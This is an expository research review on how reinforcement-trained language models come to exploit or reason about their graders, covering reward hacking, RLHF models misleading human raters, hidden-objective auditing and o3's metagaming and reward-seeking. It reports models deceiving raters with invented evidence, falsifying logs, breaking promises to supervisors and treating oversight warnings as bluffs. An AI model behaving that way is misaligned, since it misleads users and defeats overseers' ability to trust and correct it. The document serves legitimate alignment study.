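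But even 512 attempts are only about one ten-thousandth of the number R1-Zero made. Capacity is therefore no real obstacle to learning a quirk, but it is a serious obstacle to learning psychology from scratch. Grades can reinforce a behaviour that exploits a general human weakness only after the model has produced it by accident. A mathematics model could easily stumble on the word "clearly", which is common in proofs and might lead a hurried rater to skip a step, but it would be very unlikely to stumble on an appeal to the rater's sympathy. If the appeal took ten particular words, and the model had a one-in-a-hundred chance of choosing each in turn, the whole phrase would appear about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Even if it did appear and earned a pass, that one pass wouldn't show why it had worked.

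A learner that already has ideas about people can learn much more from the same reward. Ten bits can select one of 1,024 descriptions of a grader, whether each description is a single line or a detailed account of how tired readers behave. Because the bits only have to select a description the learner already has, what it learned from earlier training on human text may matter more than how many grades it receives.

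Overseers can also give feedback that carries more information. Mathematicians gave each proof for DeepSeekMath-V2 one of three marks, which can carry up to 1.58 bits. If a grader marks each of twenty steps in a proof right or wrong, the marks together could carry up to 20 bits. Finer scales help less than they appear to. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

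Written comments could make a larger difference. At 3 bits per token, a 100-token comment holds about 300 bits, as much as 640 pass-or-fail grades at a pass rate of 10%. The model can learn from this information only if training uses the words themselves, for example by having the model read the comment and revise its answer. If the overseers first turn the comment into a score, the model gets only the information in the score. A comment can also include direct information about the grader, such as "I lost the thread on page two", which shows that somebody was reading. A learner could hardly work that out from a zero.

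### The same grades under different intentions

Even an unlimited supply of grades could leave a learner ignorant of what its overseers want. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove several results about this problem for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on a verifier's grades. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer but may also accept some wrong ones. They then ask what anyone could learn from the fullest possible training record, which contains every problem, answer and grade, and the model's parameters and updates.

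In an invented example, a verifier for multiplication problems checks only the last two digits. For 37 × 48, it accepts the correct answer, 1,776, but also 9,976. Two teams of overseers use this verifier. The first wants whole products but wrote a careless check, while the second needs only the last two digits. Both teams start with the same model, and the random choices in training happen to come out the same way. The two models therefore write the same first answer, receive the same grade and make the same update, and this continues through the rest of training. The two training records are identical, even though 9,976 is an error for the first team and an acceptable answer for the second.

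The first result, Proposition 4.1, follows from this. A monitor is a program that looks for accepted errors using only the record. No monitor can detect whether there are any, because it will raise an alarm for both teams or for neither. Adding randomness to training or to the monitor doesn't help, because the chance of an alarm is still the same for both teams.

Proposition 4.2 assumes that the monitor already knows some accepted answers are wrong and has to identify them. However the accepted answers divide into right and wrong, swapping the two groups would leave the record unchanged, because the verifier would still accept the same answers. The monitor's verdict on a particular answer would therefore be right under one division and wrong under the other, so its worst-case chance of error is at least 50%.

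Proposition 4.3 is about a controller, a program that adjusts training as it goes, which is meant to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. If the accepted errors and the correct answers were swapped, the controller would need to make the opposite adjustment, but it would make the same one because the record would be the same. No controller that uses only the record can guarantee success in both cases. The usual penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model can't guarantee it either, because that penalty also doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

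These results rule out guarantees, but a monitor with other knowledge can still succeed. For example, a monitor that can multiply will detect that 9,976 is the wrong product. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can exclude some of the possibilities their proofs depend on.

They also show how badly training can go without such knowledge. A small Qwen model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each problem included a hint that began wrongly but ended with the correct two digits, so copying the hint earned a pass. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and answers that it rejected, and then trained with GRPO. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

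Their analysis helps explain how this can happen. In its simplest case, a model answering one problem gives the correct answer 20% of the time, a wrong answer that is accepted 40% of the time, and an answer that is rejected 40% of the time. The first two earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which of them wins out. Training pushes each up in proportion to how common it already is, so it pushes the accepted error up twice as hard. In a set of simulations, correctness improved when errors began as a tenth of the accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began as three-tenths, and fell throughout when they began as half.

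Audits can push training away from errors that the verifier accepts. When Moya and colleagues used audits to reveal whether accepted answers were correct, the model reached 97.2% correct with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter of them audited. But audits also give the learner information about its overseers. If copied hints passed the verifier and then failed an audit, the learner could infer that there was a second check and that it covered more than the last two digits.

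The propositions are about programs that monitor or control training, so applying them to the learner is an inference. It seems fairly safe, because the record includes the model's own parameters. If these come out the same whatever the overseers wanted, then nothing that training has put into them can depend on what the overseers wanted, and the rewards show only what the grader accepts.

This inference keeps the verifier the same while the overseers' intentions vary. But people choose a verifier because of what they want, and a learner that knew how people choose could treat the choice as evidence of what they want, much as the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* treated Alice's silence about lava. Even then, two learners that see the same rewards can reach opposite conclusions if they start with different beliefs about people. Suppose that people who want whole products write a check of only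 the last two digits 5% of the time, and that people who want only those two digits write one 90% of the time. After seeing rewards from such a check, a learner that started with odds of 99 to 1 that people want whole products will end with odds of 5.5 to 1 that they do and that the check was careless. A learner that started with even odds will end with odds of 18 to 1 that they wanted only the last two digits.

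The ambiguity also does little to stop a learner from finding out what the grader accepts. A learner that can multiply could discover that 9,976 passes and keep exploiting the gap without ever determining whether the overseers intended it.

### Habits without any idea of a grader

A model can also come to suit its grader without representing the grader, as in the earlier example of a model that pads its answers because long ones score higher. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, described the mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that in many cases it is better to think of reward as something that shapes a trained system than as something the system learns to want, and wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves". For example, reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever processes led the system to recognise trash, look for it and put it away, even if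 the system doesn't care about the reward or know that anyone gave it.

Turner was arguing about what trained systems value, but the same mechanism applies to what they know. Suppose an AI judge slightly prefers proofs with headings. A model writes eight proofs with headings and eight without. Five of the proofs with headings pass, and three of those without. Half of all the proofs pass, so under GRPO each pass has an advantage of +1 and each fail −1. The proofs with headings total +2 and the others −2, so the update makes headings more common. Chance could easily produce such a split in one group, but a real preference will produce it on average over thousands of groups. The model can learn to use headings this way without having any belief about a judge.

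The main reply is that when a model faces many different graders, learning a separate habit for each can take more grades than learning a general representation of what graders accept. Suppose, as an invented example, that each habit takes 22 grades to learn, the minimum in the table for a pass rate of 10%, and that the general representation takes 2,000 grades plus 2 more for each grader. With one grader, the habit takes far fewer grades. The totals are equal at 100 graders, and at 500 the separate habits take 11,000 grades while the general representation takes 3,000. A system that can predict what each grader will accept should also score higher than one that simply does the task, wherever what the grader accepts differs from what the task requires.

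This reply overstates how much training favours long-term gains. An update favours whatever did better in the latest batch, so it can't favour a general representation that takes 2,000 grades to learn just because it would save more grades later. The representation would have to be useful while it was still half-formed, or exist already. The model may also learn simple habits first. Once a habit gets every attempt at a problem accepted, GRPO produces no signal from that problem, so further training on it wouldn't reinforce a more general approach. These obstacles would be weaker for models that had already learned such a representation from human text. Some experiments have tried to measure what trained models believe about their graders.

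A model could also represent graders in general without representing people, just as it could learn a rule about the first 600 words of a proof without representing a reader. If programmers often forget to test what happens when a program receives no input, a model could learn that tests rarely cover that case without connecting this to programmers.

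## Evidence that models learn what their graders reward by mistake

Models learn to produce errors that their graders accept. Researchers have found this with reward models, AI judges and simple stand-ins for human raters, and some of the errors also fool people. In most of these experiments, the model learned the grader's weaknesses from reward alone. The model that acted most as if it knew something about graders had first read about their weaknesses in documents.

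### Human raters in a hurry

Early work studied sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and others reported that a language model trained to be helpful had become more sycophantic. They also showed that a model could mislead people, but in that part of the study they had told it to do so.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave no such instruction. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the grader is usually a reward model. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The team trained the model against a reward model and hired 35 people to judge its answers. Each person had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment.

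The team ran this experiment with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the team used a simpler stand-in for the raters. In a pilot study, raters had relied on a few easy tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. This stand-in agreed with real raters almost as well as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

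| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more correct in any of the three cases. The raters in the first column ended up doing worse than chance, since guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. The trained model reportedly defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, passed the raters' own tests, and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

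None of this shows that the models knew they were misleading anyone. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) at spotting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers. The model may have had no internal sign of deceiving people, or a probe built for one kind of fault may have missed another.

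These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters had little time. People with more time to check would presumably have caught more.

### What an AI judge lets through

Newer evidence comes from AI judges that grade with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this grading can go wrong. The judge may misapply the rubric, which they call verifier failure, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

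The Scale AI team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them in others. A panel of three still stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, regraded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, and the weak one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. During training the Qwen model saw the questions but never the rubrics, so it could learn about the rubrics only from the scores.

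With the weak judge, the model's training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

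These shares are hard to interpret because even random mistakes by a judge would produce some wrong credits. Suppose 1,000 criteria had no credit at the last check, the model now meets 100 of them, and the judge wrongly credits 3% of the other 900, or 27. Then 27 of the 127 new credits, or 21%, are wrong, even if the model has learned nothing about the judge. The strong judge's steady rates could come mostly from such random mistakes.

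A rising share of wrong credits is also ambiguous. If the model later has fewer real improvements left to make and meets only 30 new criteria, the same 3% error rate makes about half of the new credits wrong. The gap between the weak judge's score and the panel's is better evidence, because random errors disappear as often as they appear and so couldn't keep raising the weak judge's score while the panel's stayed flat.

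An outside test, HealthBench, showed the same pattern. On its medical conversations, scored with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrong credits again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Size made little difference in this range, although a more capable learner should in principle find more of a grader's blind spots.

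The team had another AI model describe why the judges were wrong in 53,447 cases, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

| What the judge did | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a drug's benefits and risks, and the answer gives only the benefits |
| Assumed something that the answer never stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to seek urgent care, and the answer only calls the symptom serious |
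| Accepted something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular blood test, and the answer discusses blood tests in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This looks more like a general drift towards answers that seem to cover everything than like the model working out the judge's weaknesses and exploiting the easiest, which would probably have shifted the mix.

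Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how far the model had come to write as if it could see the rubrics. They had it write an answer with a rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write the same words with and without the rubric. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it would give a difference of ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. An average difference of zero would mean that seeing the rubric no longer made the model more likely to write those answers.

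With the strong judge, this gap kept narrowing until the end of training, so the model had learned much of what the rubrics required from scores alone, without ever seeing the rubrics. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing or widened again partway through training, although the judge's score kept rising. The model trained with the weak judge seems to have learned roughly what the rubrics required at first, and later mostly what that judge would accept.

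### When the rubric is the problem

The second kind of failure appeared even with the strong judge. Comparing medical answers from before and after training, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

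The likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, nine for facts to mention and one for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer that mentions four of the facts scores 0.5. A long answer that mentions seven but makes a false claim scores 0.7, so GRPO would favour it.

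In the actual run, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for avoiding faults slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became much longer and included more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could mislead. This is true for both people and models that write rubrics, and the trained model benefited from it without needing to know it. The evidence that this caused the result is only correlational, though, and the team ran each setting once.

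A smaller experiment suggests that a model may learn style and format first from a rubric. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria, using Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, and still failed some criteria about content and facts. One plausible reason is that reward can make a model use a familiar format more often but can't supply a fact it lacks.

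This is weak evidence. The researchers sorted the criteria by keyword. The average score rose only from 0.756 to 0.795, and they measured it on the same 81 prompts they had used to pick the best of ten versions of the model. When a different judge graded fresh answers, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be chance. Better formatting also isn't reward hacking if the overseers asked for it.

A model doesn't automatically learn to exploit every weakness in its judge. Rao and Callison-Burch report a separate test in which the same judge recognised only 14% of answers that were too long, compared with 70% of those that were too short. Yet after training against this judge, the model's answers to the 81 prompts became a third shorter. The rubrics may have given long answers no advantage, or 50 steps may have been too few for the model to learn to write them.

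Sometimes a model finds a weakness in its grader that no human examiner would share. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone on which AI agents carry out tasks such as answering email. The grader uses fixed rules to check details such as which email the agent replied to, and an AI judge to assess free text. When the team at Meta used an early version of this grader to supply rewards, the agent learned to send increasingly complex text that contained no real answer. This text overwhelmed the judge, which passed it. The problem arose in search tasks, where the final message was the only action the grader expected. The team stopped it by adding a general check on the style of messages.

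Froger and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They report that their grader agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, but those attempts came from running various models on the benchmark. High accuracy on such attempts is a poor guide to how accurate a grader will be on a model trained with its rewards.

### A model that had read about reward models

In the experiments above, models learned to exploit weaknesses in their graders because training rewarded it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, instead gave a model written information about the weaknesses of reward models and tested whether training would lead it to act on that information. They wanted a model with a known hidden objective so that other teams could practise discovering it.

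The researchers began by inventing 52 biases, such as reward models preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense, or Spanish answers that contain a colour word. An AI model wrote about 520,000 documents, such as memos and paper abstracts, that treated these biases as the findings of an Oxford study. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to predict the documents. On multiple-choice questions about them, the average probability the model assigned to the right answer rose from 42% to 90%, but its behaviour hardly changed.

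Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and removed examples where any of the other five could have applied. It first imitated responses from a model that they had told to maximise its reward-model score, then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the 47 biases. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the chance, with margins of error of 2 to 4 points.

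| Stage | 47 reinforced biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates aren't zero because, for example, some recipes contain chocolate anyway. The important change is in the last column, where the model's use of the other five biases more than doubled from about 20%, although training never rewarded them. If the model had learned 47 separate habits, that rate should have stayed about the same.

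The model learned about those five biases from the documents. When Marks and colleagues repeated the training without the documents, the model exploited biases at substantially lower rates. Reward for chocolate in recipes could not have taught it that colour words in Spanish would also score well. The experiment therefore shows how a model can use knowledge of its grader, but leaves open whether reward could teach it that knowledge. This fits the argument that a few bits of reward can select a description a model already has, because reward for exploiting some of the listed biases led the model to act on the rest.

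The team also tested biases that were new to the model. They gave it several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered bias, and asked it about an unrelated article. After training, the model sometimes applied the new bias in its answer. It did so more often when the article attributed the bias to reward models than when it named others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. This suggests that the model had linked what it read about reward models in general to what it should write, since the result is hard to explain as a set of habits.

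Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Their model also began to exploit held-out biases more often. But a version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers exploited those biases less than it had after training on the documents. The researchers suspect their filtering left in examples where a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, which may have taught the model to leave it out.

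The more striking result, for newly described biases, was much weaker in the replication. Llama favoured biases attributed to reward models only slightly over the others, with largely overlapping margins of error, whereas the original model's preference had grown by 11 percentage points over training. Only the result for held-out biases clearly replicated with a different model and training method. Marks and Treutlein also worked on the replication, so it is less independent than a test by a separate group would be.

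Sheshadri and colleagues also found one pattern of activity inside their model that appeared both when it exploited quite different biases, such as adding needless decimal places and recommending films, and when it read the documents about those biases. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism. But in the original Llama model, the same pattern had responded to chemistry and technology as well as to machine learning, so it is unclear what the pattern represents.

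### Human shortcuts without a human

Most of the grader weaknesses that models learned from reward also appear when people mark exams. Tired examiners, for example, give full marks for half an answer or assume that a student meant something the student never wrote. Reward models may have these weaknesses because they copy human judgments, and AI judges may have them because they learned from human writing. Alternatively, any quick check of a long answer may tend to fail in these ways, whether a person or an AI does it.

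A model can exploit each of these weaknesses without any idea of a human, just as it can learn to use headings because a judge rewards them without believing anything about the judge. Answers that cover more topics would also impress a hurried reader, but the meaningless messages in *Gaia2*, which also came from reward, would not have impressed anyone.

Testing a model with a different grader from the one used in training should help show whether it learned habits or knowledge of people, and two of these studies did this. Wen and colleagues trained their models against imitations of raters and then tested them on real people, who were also more easily fooled. But the imitations were designed to judge as people do, so habits that worked on them would work on people too. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel did not rate highly much of what the weak judge had. That suggests the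 model learned about a particular judge, but the panel may have had fewer human weaknesses to exploit.

A sharper test would hold out some biases, as Marks and colleagues did, but use real human shortcuts instead of invented biases and leave out the documents. Researchers would reward a model for exploiting some of these shortcuts and see whether it began to exploit others. The run without documents came close to this, but its biases had nothing in common except the reward models that supposedly held them. Human shortcuts are more connected. For example, a reader who is short of time will probably both skip steps and trust a confident tone. If a model rewarded for exploiting the first habit began to exploit the second, and it hadn't already known that the two go together, it would have learned something about people from its grades.

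## Evidence that models form beliefs about graders and act on them

A model that acts on beliefs about its grader, rather than only on learned habits, should change its behaviour when it learns that the grader rewards something else. In 2026, researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for such beliefs by reading what models wrote while reasoning. They also trained models to hold new beliefs about graders and measured how their behaviour changed. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the models think about graders more and side with them more often, but much of what the models believed was vague or wrong.

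### What o3 wrote about its graders

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI read the chains of thought of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They looked at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before it had any safety or alignment training.

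They were looking for metagaming, which is reasoning about how something outside the task grades or oversees the model. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player might open a dangerous door because they assume the person running the game won't kill everyone in the first hour. Reasoning can be metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or can't decide whether it is in training or in a test, but not if the task itself explains all the grading.

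Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Over the run, the share of attempts at these tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the run contained no alignment environments. The share stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks, so the model had not simply started to call everything an alignment test. An AI monitor that checked the chains of thought for metagaming in the broader sense found that it rose on both kinds of task.

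Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether metagaming increased only because the model's reasoning got longer, since a model that writes more will mention more things. They used a test called Log Falsification, in which the model records readings above a permitted limit and can avoid a penalty by faking them. The share of attempts with metagaming climbed steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

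The remarks also depended on how the model's score would affect its deployment. In another test, the model answered questions after learning that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and its remarks about being evaluated became much more common over the run. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block deployment, so the model had no reason to do badly on purpose, and the remarks didn't increase. If they were only a verbal tic, they would probably have increased in both versions.

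Reward for cheating doesn't seem to explain the rise, because successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments throughout this period, as far as the researchers could observe. But thinking about a grader can also help a model that solves the task honestly. A programmer who guesses that hidden tests will include an empty list is more likely to write code that handles one. One of the researchers later said in an online discussion that o3 reasoned about graders in much the same way during ordinary bug-fixing, but hardly at all on very simple programming problems or single research questions in a chat. This fits the idea that the reasoning appears where it might help.

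The model's behaviour didn't always change when it reasoned more about graders. One test asks the model to fill in a private survey about the powers it would like, then to give a copy to a safety board that can refuse those powers. Over the run, the model considered more kinds of oversight and more ideas about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. An earlier study by Schoen and others found that remarks about alignment tests affected how often the released version of o3 misbehaved. In most individual cases, though, the chain of thought goes back and forth so much that it is consistent with several explanations of the model's actions.

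### The same tests after alignment training

OpenAI gave o3 alignment training before releasing it, and the effect on metagaming varied widely across tests. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% of attempts to 58.3% in a test that assigns an impossible programming task to see whether the model will falsely claim to have finished it. In the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

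Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two possible explanations for the last result. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, so that it no longer needed to think about a grader. Or it may have learned to leave the grader out of its written reasoning while still taking it into account. They were working on ways to tell the two apart.

A more mundane possibility is that alignment training included many situations like this one and made honest reporting a habit. The model would then have no need to work out who is checking, so it would have stopped thinking about graders in this test without acquiring a better motive. The result from the deployment test counts against the most hopeful interpretation, that alignment training removed the tendency altogether.

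Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of the model's turns in ChatGPT. The samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable. Both rates include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

### An odd number and a hint about the grader

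A more direct approach is to show a model what a grader supposedly rewards and see whether the model complies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late o3 checkpoint. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

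Across many variations of this toy environment, the wording greatly affected how often models followed the hint, but the late checkpoint consistently followed it more often than either an early checkpoint or the released o3. It still sometimes did so when told that following the hint would be misaligned, or when warned that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

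This looks like reward-seeking, which means a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. It differs from metagaming, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. It also differs from reward hacking. A programming model could learn to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit, without considering reward, and a reward-seeker could do honest work because it expects the grader to reward that.

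The toy environment is hard to interpret because the hint is so conspicuous that a model might take it for part of the puzzle. Models can also recognise a conflict between a grader and a user as a test. In one example, a model appeared loyal to users, but it reasoned that it should side with them because graders would reward it for doing so. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, similarly treated such a conflict as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. A prompt that describes the grader can therefore miss reward-seeking in the models that are best at it.

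### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The full paper on the same study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how to avoid this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader through training, while leaving the prompt unchanged. The researchers train the model on documents written as if some claim were true, as Marks and colleagues did with their invented biases.

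The claims in the main experiments are about choices of Python style where neither option is better. One choice is whether to build a list with a single compact expression, called a list comprehension, or with a loop that adds items one at a time. The others are whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors or stop when something goes wrong. A model has no obvious reason to think a grader would care about these choices more than anyone else would.

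An early version of the method gave the model one belief, such as that the grader prefers comprehensions. If the model then wrote more comprehensions, it might have been trying to please the grader, or it might have assumed that users would like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and began to write comprehensions.

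They therefore set the grader against another party with the opposite preference. The procedure for comprehensions, with users as the other party, goes as follows:

1. Write descriptions of a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and of one in which users prefer loops.
2. Have a language model turn each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents describe what the grader and users want, but never show an AI acting on it, so that the model can't simply copy the behaviour.
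3. Train one copy of the model on both sets, about 20 million tokens in all.
4. Train another copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of these preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The difference between the two counts is the grader gap:

grader gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

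Here f is the feature, such as comprehensions, and R is the share of programs that contain it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the grader gap is 30 points, so the model leans towards the grader. The gap would be zero if both copies used them equally often, and negative if the model leaned towards users. A general habit of writing comprehensions raises both rates equally, so it doesn't change the gap.

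A difference in percentages can understate a change when a feature is already very common or very rare. The researchers therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds, which converts a rate R to ln(R / (1 − R)). On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is a change of 0.41, while going from 95% to 99% is 1.65.

The gap is better evidence that a model represents a grader than anything the model writes about graders. The tasks don't describe what the grader wants, so the model has to connect what it read about graders with the task and give that more weight than what it read about users. Some of the gap could still come from the documents, since those about graders may have been more believable or more closely tied to programming. But every checkpoint read the same documents, so these differences can't easily explain a change in the gap from one checkpoint to the next.

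### How the grader gap changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, again before any safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which they included as a control because they expected it to matter least to a model writing code. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. The copies then wrote code in 14 tests. Ten of the tests involved decisions such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

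During training, the average gap in favour of the grader grew, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. For each of the three comparisons with the grader, the researchers estimated a practically 100% probability that the average gap had grown from the early to the late checkpoint.

The rise was clear in a set of short Python tasks and in a test about keeping a promise, but smaller and sometimes absent in a test that combined coding with moral dilemmas and in longer programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The models may have recalled the documents less often in those settings.

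The comparison with other parties rules out a general increase in obedience to whoever the documents described, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. Better recall of what each party wanted would widen a gap only where the model already preferred one party, so the gap between users and EU law could stay small if the model had no strong preference between them. Højmark and colleagues separately examined this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents. They concluded that neither could adequately account for the rise.

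All of this comes from one training run of one model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* mentions that more recent runs also showed increases in written metagaming, so the result is less likely to be a complete accident. But nobody has yet measured the grader gap on another developer's training run.

### A broken promise

Because the choice of quotation marks has low stakes, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In others, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task by any means. The models then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although they needed it to finish the job. The table shows how often they broke the promise in about 300 attempts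 per case.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The pattern was similar in Log Falsification, with a small gap early in training and a large one later. The documents described situations much like those in the tests, so the models didn't have to generalise far.

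Most of the change at the late checkpoint came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Before reading any documents, this checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished. It seems to have been acting as though finishing was what counted. It could reasonably have concluded this from training that rewarded it for completing tasks, without knowing who had set them.

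The results for the early checkpoint are harder to interpret because both copies broke the promise much less often than the same checkpoint had before reading the documents. The researchers suspect that thousands of documents about honesty and promises made honesty more prominent in general, whichever party favoured it. The two copies can still be compared, since both read about honesty, but the training changed more than the belief it was supposed to change. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after this training.

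The o3 checkpoints sometimes acted to please the grader without mentioning it, so reading their written reasoning alone would have missed some of these cases. In a separate set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

### Checking the measurement on models with known aims

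With a real model, nobody knows in advance whom it favours, so a large grader gap might only reflect a flaw in the method. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published: one to please graders, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. The copy trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

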